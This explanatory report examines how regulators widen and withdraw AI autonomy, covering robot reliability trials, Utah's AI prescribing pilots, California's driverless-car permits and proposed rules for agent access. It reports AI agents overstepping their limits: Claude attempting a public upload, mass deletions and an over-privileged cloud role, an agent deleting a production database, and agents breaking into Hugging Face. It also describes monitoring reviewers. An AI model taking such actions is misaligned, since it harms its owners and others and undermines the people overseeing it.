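The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and that manufacturers will need an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess their products. A model that decides when a robot arm must stop probably counts as an AI-based safety function, but a fixed speed limit probably doesn't, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep the stopping rule simple.

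### How reliable robots are

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One model kept track of the workflow and another moved the arms and hands of a humanoid robot, which picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

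At that rate, 1,000 tasks produce about 40 failures, and the chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure is 44% (0.96²⁰). The true rate is also uncertain. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving. If the 96% came from 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run failure rate would be 11 to 135 per 1,000 tasks, compared with 30 to 54 if it came from 1,000 attempts.

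General-purpose language models do worse, though the work is harder and more varied. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which the same model controlled a physical robot with two arms and scored 41.2% over 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times.

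These numbers will soon be out of date. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 19.6% on XDOF's test, and no model had unfolded a T-shirt in 143 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra has since unfolded one. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks on which the best system completed 43% of tasks at least four times in five, up from 25% three months before. An owner who bases a robot's limits on what the current model can do will have to revise them every few months, but a speed limit chosen to protect the people nearby can stay the same.

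In tests before these latest models, Anthropic found that the interface a model used to control a robot affected the score as much as the model did. Models mostly failed when they drove the joints directly and did better when they supervised a controller trained for the movement. In this case the narrower permission also gave better results, so an owner has little reason to give a model direct control of the joints.

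### What a failure costs

A success rate groups together events with very different consequences. If the robot at Mercedes drops a bracket, a worker picks it up. If it puts a bracket in the wrong container and nobody notices, a car may get the wrong part. If it bumps into someone but still delivers the bracket, a test that checks only the container records a success. XDOF's staff marked collisions and failed grasps separately, which gives an owner more information about safety than the success rate does.

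Suppose each bracket error costs €2 to put right. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected loss is

1,000 × 4% × €2 = €80.

Now suppose another robot operates a valve in a chemical plant and fails only once in 10,000 tasks, but each failure bursts a pipe and costs €5 million:

1,000 × 0.01% × €5,000,000 = €500,000.

The second robot fails 400 times less often, and its expected loss is 6,250 times larger.

Ordinary reliability trials don't test whether someone can manipulate a robot into unsafe actions. DeepMind released a test of whether disguised requests can get a robot's model to do something unsafe, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an older robotics model. However, Argon is not the model that moved the arms at Mercedes. A relief valve would protect the chemical plant whether the robot was manipulated or simply made a mistake. If the valve meant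 a €20,000 clean-up instead of a burst pipe, the expected loss over 1,000 tasks would fall from €500,000 to €2,000.

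## Utah's staged permission for AI to prescribe medicines

Utah is deciding in public how far to trust an AI system's record, because the law normally requires a licensed clinician to prescribe medicine and the state publishes the terms on which it waives that rule. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised it to pilot AI prescribing, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is now prescribing for some patients.

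The permission comes from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend a rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the regulator of the company's industry agrees. Utah calls the program a regulatory sandbox, which is unrelated to a sandbox in computing.

### What Nolla's AI may prescribe

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla's AI may diagnose and treat only mild forms of acne, with creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order any oral medicine, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules, called hard stops, block the case or pass it to a physician if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the medicine unsafe. Hard stops depend on the information the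 system has, so they will miss a pregnancy that the patient doesn't yet know about.

Physicians check the AI's work in three stages:

1. Two Utah physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Physicians review the decisions each week, after the prescriptions have gone out.
3. Physicians check at least 10% of cases each month, plus every reported injury or disagreement.

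According to Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the first stage ends at the 100th patient and the second at the 500th, and the last check is a weekly sample. Before the pilot can move past the first stage, the AI and the physicians must have agreed in at least 95% of cases, the AI must have missed no hard stops, and Nolla must then apply.

### The earlier pilot for repeat prescriptions

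Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
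2. The system checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for a newer version of the prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent tests and changes in health.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

The two pilots limit the AI in different ways:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Renew an existing prescription | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
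| Medicines | 192 at first, of which the state has removed two | A few creams and gels |
| Main exclusions | Controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes of treatment | Oral medicines, minors, pregnancy, severe acne |
| Review before sending | First 250 patients, under the original terms | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

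Nolla's AI makes the harder decision because it has to diagnose the patient. But the harm from a wrong cream is usually irritated skin, while Doctronic's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and mistakenly renewing either could contribute to a serious bleed.

Few results are public. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Reviewers rated the risk in cases where the AI and the physicians had disagreed from none to "minor-to-moderate". A physician still had to approve every renewal, and the office thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about performance. It had only anecdotal evidence of benefits from round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

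The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (1 December 2026) describes the pilot as still running, so the state has presumably extended it.

### Scope and review

Each agreement sets what the AI may do and, separately, how closely people check it. Only the checking has a planned way to loosen, since a company that meets its benchmarks can apply for lighter review. A good record of prescribing other acne medicines doesn't entitle Nolla to add isotretinoin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, allows the company to offer only what its proposal describes and requires all the parties to sign any change to that proposal.

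In the loss formula, the list of medicines determines R, the set of harmful actions within reach. Nolla's AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, however badly it misjudges a case. Reviewing prescriptions before they are sent lowers the probability that a bad one reaches a patient. Reviewing them afterwards is too late to prevent that, but a physician may still reach the patient before the medicine does much harm, and may spot a fault that would affect other patients.

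Reviewing the AI's current work less closely and letting it prescribe new drugs also require different evidence. A hundred decisions about acne creams help predict the next hundred, so they can support lighter review of the same work, but they are almost no help in predicting how the AI would handle a drug it has never prescribed.

Utah has widened the overall scope of AI prescribing by signing more agreements. One with Legion Health covers only psychiatric maintenance medicines, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, while Nolla's goes beyond renewals. Doctronic's record can't have justified Nolla's wider scope, since renewing a blood-pressure prescription doesn't test whether an AI can diagnose.

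### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check n cases and find no harmful error. Let p be the probability of a harmful error in one case. If the cases are independent and p is the same in all of them, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set that chance to 5%:

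(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n cases without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that the AI's error rate is below about 3/n. This means that an AI with a higher error rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this AI's error rate is that low.

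| Clean cases | Error rate below | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's first stage, original terms |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's first two stages |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Doctronic's first two stages |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | Neither pilot's full-review stages |

A single error loosens the bound considerably. With one error in 500 cases, the upper limit is about 0.95% instead of 0.6%. (The same arithmetic decides how many miles a driverless car must cover to show that it is safe.)

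An error rate just under 3% may be acceptable for acne creams, because most errors would do little harm and the patient can stop using the cream. For blood thinners, even 1.2% would be alarming, since it could mean up to 120 harmful errors in 10,000 renewals.

The benchmark for agreement is much weaker than a clean record. If the AI agrees with the physicians in 95 of 100 cases, its true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. Some disagreements aren't errors, since two dermatologists may reasonably prefer different creams. But the rate would be 95% whether the other five prescriptions were harmless differences or dangerous, so the severity of each disagreement matters more than the percentage.

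The rule against missed hard stops is stricter, but only cases that should have triggered a hard stop count towards n. If ten of Nolla's first 100 patients are pregnant or have another excluding condition and the system catches all ten, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. Testers could get a much tighter bound by feeding the system several hundred invented patients who should all be refused.

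Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. In that study, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

Evidence builds up slowly once a pilot reaches the sampling stage. If Nolla's AI wrote 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 200 of them, checking 30,000 would take twelve and a half years, but a pilot can last at most three. If ten of each month's 2,000 prescriptions were harmful, the sample would include one on average, and none in about 35% of months.

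### When the bound fails

The first patients may not resemble later ones. People who volunteer for an AI pilot may be younger and healthier than average, and Doctronic's first 250 could have included hardly anyone on blood thinners. Utah has since partly addressed this by requiring each group of medicines to have its own 250 prescriptions, and the state's approval, before it leaves the first phase. If the groups are the nine classes listed in the agreement, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group moves on.

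The original agreement counted patients, but the new rule counts prescriptions. A patient may renew four medicines after one conversation with the AI, and a mistake in that conversation could affect all four renewals, so they aren't four independent cases.

The bound also covers only errors that the reviewer can see. A physician who reads the AI's notes won't learn about a herbal supplement that the AI never asked about. If physicians notice half of all harmful errors, a clean record of 100 cases only supports an upper bound of 6%. If they noticed 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study, the bound would be 22%. Physicians reading patients' records should do much better than that, and Nolla's use of two reviewers helps, but two people who look at the same poor photograph may make the same mistake.

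A physician who approves a prescription before the patient has taken any of it can't observe harms that appear later. For example, an anti-inflammatory drug can damage the kidneys over months, and overuse of clindamycin encourages resistant bacteria that may infect other people.

A track record also comes from a particular version of the system. In its proposal, Doctronic promises "continuous system optimization", in which clinical outcomes feed back into the AI's training, so the AI in the third phase may differ from the one physicians checked in the first. People disagree about whether a track record carries over to a new model.

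Finally, p describes ordinary patients, not people trying to trick the system. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's AI under adversarial use. The state replied that its safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. Limiting the AI's scope this way is sensible, because even a clean record would not show what happens once people learn which answers get them a prescription.

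### The medical board's request to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They said that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and that "AI or other financial motivations" must not override the duty to protect patients.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician still reviewed every refill, so the pilot was already "operating safely at the standard of care". It added that the state had no financial interest in the outcome, that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It reminded the members that they could issue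 such letters only from public meetings.

The main reason answered the members' objection only for the first phase. They were worried about an AI acting alone, which the later phases are designed to allow. Once a group of medicines reaches the second phase, the state will have to defend the pilot on its results. The agreement makes this harder because it names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Nolla's 95% pass mark is an improvement.

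The board did gain influence. It now has a working group that comments on proposals, and outside evaluators will examine new ones.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, goes further and argues that such tools shouldn't practise medicine autonomously at all, according to a news summary that Responsibility2nd (2026) reposted in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*. Nolla's case, in the same summary, is that its app costs $4.99 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit. The company also claims that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. Doctronic points to a shortage of primary care physicians, which affects at least part of every Utah county except five.

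These replies don't answer Whyte's objection of principle, but they do identify a harm that refusing could cause, which is that a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure pills. To weigh that harm against the AI's errors, the state needs to know how many patients go without medicine now and how often physicians' own renewals are wrong, and the AI's rates of agreement with physicians don't measure either.

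Utah's policy office has since drafted a law whose approach to review is close to the board's. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the 24 November draft, "meaningful review" means that a clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, and approval by a clinician with too many cases and too little time don't count. By that definition, patients in the second and third stages of both pilots get no meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under temporary agreements like the pilots', and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

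### Who answers for a prescription, and what stops the AI

Every prescription in the pilots goes out under a physician's name and licence. The AI is in effect using the physician's credential, and after the first stage it does so before any physician has seen the case. In Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, although the office tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

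If Nolla's pilot has a severe patient injury, a data breach or a critical system failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. A missed benchmark only keeps the pilot from advancing.

Doctronic's 2025 agreement has no such automatic return to full review. If the company fails to meet an obligation, the state may ask for more reports and a plan, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. Either side may also end it at any time, for any reason.

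Nolla's trigger is better because nobody has to negotiate while patients are at risk. It still depends on somebody noticing the injury and connecting it with the prescription, which may take weeks when a physician reads only one case in ten. Nolla also needs enough physicians on call to resume full review, which is ten times the caseload of a 10% sample. If they can't keep up, patients will wait or the physicians will start approving prescriptions without reading them.

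## California's permits for driverless cars

California passed its law on driverless cars in 2012, so it has far more experience than Utah in expanding what a machine is allowed to do. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits that let software control a car's steering, brakes and motor on public streets. Two of its decisions to withdraw permits are relevant to AI agents.

### Three permits and a separate approval for passengers

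The current rules date from 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the order in which a manufacturer must proceed:

1. It tests its cars with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over.
2. It tests them with no driver.
3. It puts them into commercial service.

In each of the two testing stages, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles for ordinary cars or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Every application also needs a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that the vehicle is safe. According to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, the safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV evaluates its substance. Before allowing commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the system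 poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

A permit applies only within the conditions the car is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. These conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain, serve the same purpose as an agent's permission scope. Cruise, owned by General Motors, received its first deployment permit in 2021. The permit covered part of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles an hour.

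Seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. For a modification, the permit holder must meet new requirements for test miles and submit a new safety case. Utah's agreements plan only for lighter review of the same work, whereas California also has a set procedure for widening the scope. The DMV can also narrow a permit by limiting the size of the fleet, where and how fast it drives, or the weather it drives in.

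A driverless taxi service needs approval from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own requirements for companies that carry passengers in driverless cars. Either agency can stop the service. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements before it authorised any expansion there, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Driverless taxis still got full access to the city in August 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco* (2023).

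Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to order its cars out. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send the manufacturer a notice, which it must answer within 72 hours.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

The 3/n bound from Utah's pilots shows how little a mileage requirement can prove. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, took the death rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need about

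3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it was about the same as the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

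Less serious events are more common, so they need far fewer miles:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

California's minimum is well short of all three. If a company completes 50,000 miles of driverless testing without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about 32 times the human rate. The miles driven with a safety driver add little evidence, because that driver's job is to prevent crashes. The minimum can screen out a car that fails often, but nearly all the evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver has to come from the safety case.

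Regulators and developers therefore rely on evidence they can collect sooner. California now requires companies to report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions. Reports of these events accumulate quickly, but they help to predict deaths only if the same faults cause both the events and the deaths.

Developers also use simulation. Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But people caused all of these crashes, so a simulation built from them leaves out mistakes that only a computer would make.

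Restricting where and how fast the cars can drive reduces the damage they can do while this evidence is still limited. A car at 65 miles an hour has almost five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30. Kalra and Paddock concluded that testing would not remove all the uncertainty, and recommended regulations designed to change with the technology.

### Waymo's record

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and widened its operations over more than 15 years:

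- **2009 to 2015:** Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.
- **February 2023:** Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, during which it had two collisions of the kind drivers report to the police.
- **November 2025:** It began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles.
- **March 2026:** Waymo (2026) put its driverless total at more than 220 million miles.
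- **June 2026:** The total reached 271.3 million, about 150 million of them in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

It took years to drive the first million miles, and Waymo now covers that distance about every two days.

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, it counted 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. From the percentages and the differences it gives, the numbers must be about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones where they would have had 58. The reduction varies by type of crash:

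| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the table can't show how many of the 88 rear-end crashes its cars could have avoided.

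Waymo did the analysis itself, but other researchers can check it. The analysis uses crash reports that federal rules require Waymo to file. Waymo publishes the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The human baseline comes from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

Waymo raises its baseline for human drivers' injury crashes because it assumes that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%. The baseline also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would compare better with Waymo than the average driver does. An insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent human-driven models, so older cars explain little of the gap.

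Waymo must have passed RAND's 275 million miles within days of the end of June, but this doesn't settle the question of deaths. RAND's figure applies only if no one died in those miles, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately. The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo argues that most of the miles are recent, which helps, but a fault introduced in the latest version would barely change the average.

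The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include. California's November restriction on Waymo concerned freeways.

### Cruise's suspension in October 2023

Cruise lost its permission to operate without drivers because of one crash and what the company told regulators about it. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

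Pulling over is normally a safe fallback after a collision, but here it caused harm because the software had failed to detect that someone was under the car. A plant that switches from AI to ordinary automation likewise needs to check that its fallback is safe in the equipment's current state.

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The DMV learned of this movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

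Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, gave a somewhat different account. It found that Cruise had meant to play the whole video at every meeting with officials. Fortune (2024) reports that connection problems sometimes prevented this, and that Cruise preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Yet more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings, according to Cruise's summary of the findings. In both accounts, nobody told the regulators about it. Quinn Emanuel blamed a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure.

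On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, effective immediately. That was 22 days after the crash but only 11 after the full video arrived, so the missing footage may have accounted for much of the delay. The DMV said its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing, but doing so wouldn't delay the suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and left it to Cruise to show that it had fixed the problems.

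The crash involved a car in commercial service, but California DMV's second *Order of Suspension* (2023) reasoned that the test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same unsafe way. Evidence of a fault under one permit therefore affected another, although a good record doesn't transfer as easily. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, which put it back at the first stage.

Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It later admitted giving the federal road safety agency a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The Public Utilities Commission also fined it $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). General Motors stopped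 funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's freeway ban in November 2026

The DMV's action against Waymo was faster and much narrower. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

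Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May, and in June it told the federal regulator that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides in late July after saying that it had updated its software. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

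Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is a weak defence after a dozen earlier entries into closed work zones and a repair that failed. A car that enters a work zone at freeway speed could kill several workers, and the DMV would have been wrong to wait for a crash. But nobody has published how often human drivers enter closed work zones, so the evidence doesn't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers.

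None of these incidents would appear in Waymo's crash comparison, even if it covered freeways, because the cars hit nobody. The DMV could act on them only because it also considers events that could have caused harm but did not.

Waymo kept running its service on surface streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets. It paused freeway service in its other cities too, but kept testing on freeways with people at the wheel. This put it back at the first stage on freeways, while it remained at the third on surface streets. Withdrawing only the permission in question disrupts passengers and the company much less than a full suspension, which makes it easier for a regulator to act early.

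### How far the scheme fits software agents

Several parts of California's scheme would work for agents with little change. A company can let an agent work in a test environment first, require new evidence before each extension, and revoke one permission while leaving the others in place. It can also require whoever runs the agent to hand over complete records after an incident without being asked.

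The statistical evidence is harder to reproduce for AI agents. Miles driven on city streets are similar enough to add together, but an agent's tasks vary too much for a single count. Its owner would need a separate count for each type of task, and the dangerous types may be too rare to provide much evidence.

Owners also lack a complete list of agents' failures and a human baseline to compare them with. Waymo has to report even minor collisions, while the deletion at PocketOS became public because the founder wrote about it. No one knows how often human engineers delete a production database, so an owner can't tell whether an agent does it less often.

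As with Doctronic's AI, one version's track record may not apply to the next. Waymo controls its own software and tests each version before release, but a company that rents a model from a supplier may not have that control.

Attackers also target agents, whereas other drivers seldom try to make a driverless car crash. An agent's clean record in ordinary use is therefore weaker evidence of its future safety than Waymo's miles in ordinary traffic are of Waymo's.

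Errors by different driverless cars may not be statistically independent. The three Waymo cars that entered the same construction zone all ran Waymo's software, so one fault could explain all three errors. Copies of an AI agent share a model, so their errors may not be independent either.

Access also needs to be withdrawn faster from an AI agent than from a driverless car. Six days passed between the Route 101 incident and the freeway ban, and a car can do limited damage in that time, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. For an agent with that kind of access, the two-minute emergency order is a better model than a permit review, though even two minutes would have been too slow to save the database.

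California's approach fits best where an agent repeats one narrow task, such as matching invoices to orders, and somebody can measure how well people do that task. It fits a general coding assistant poorly, because the assistant's next task may have little in common with the thousands it has already completed.

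## Rules proposed for widening and withdrawing an agent's access

Most software agents have no regulator like California's DMV, which issues and suspends permits for self-driving cars, so each organisation decides for itself when to give an agent more access and when to take it back. Government agencies, AI companies and researchers have proposed four main rules. An organisation can limit agents to low-risk tasks for now, widen their access in steps, give them broad access and review each action, or permanently reserve some control for people.

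### Low-risk tasks only

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, all from countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published guidance on AI agents. They tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

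The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An attacker gets from a support agent to the agents that handle refunds |
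| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent makes up an answer and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can find out what caused an error | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one got it wrong |

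Under the proposed rules, an agent's credentials would expire when the job is complete, and a central system would check every request against the agent's current permissions. The people who design or run the system would decide which actions need approval, without input from the agent.

Low-risk tasks are hard to identify. PocketOS's agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it deleted the live database, and booking a gym class sounds harmless. In both cases the danger came from access the owner didn't know about. The agencies partly address this by asking organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is more reliable than judging the task by its description.

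The agencies advise caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but they don't specify how to tell when that has happened. An organisation could follow this advice for years and go without useful work that an agent could have done safely.

### Access in steps

The May guidance also recommends phased deployment, so low-risk tasks are meant to be a starting point. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, emphasised this phased approach in a notice on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope, and to increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". The directorate also expects agents to become a powerful aid to cyber defence,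 so it sees a disadvantage in not using them.

Its notice recommends simulated attacks, continuous monitoring and full logs, but sets no pass marks. Utah and California do set them. Utah requires 95% agreement between Nolla's AI and physicians, for example, and California requires 50,000 test miles. Without such a figure, "confidence" is a weak criterion, because people can become confident without measuring anything.

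The May guidance covers withdrawing access in more detail. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return the system to an earlier version. They also suggest trust scores that fall after an anomaly. They don't explain how a score should rise, which matters because an attacker who controls an agent could raise its score with harmless actions.

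### Broad access, with a review of each action

Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than approval prompts because its reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study, while testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode also lets agents work for hours without interruption. Business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest programmers may have adopted it first.

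Anthropic describes three actions that the reviewer blocked inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

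The reviewer worked each time, but these cases also show how much access Claude had. A credential that couldn't affect other people's training jobs or grant full control of the account would have prevented the second and third actions even if the reviewer had missed them.

In practice, Anthropic combines broad access and review with a short list of actions that the agent may not take alone. It designed the reviewer never to approve these actions, which include sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

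### Control that stays with people

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a permanent limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They work at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into a year later. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance.

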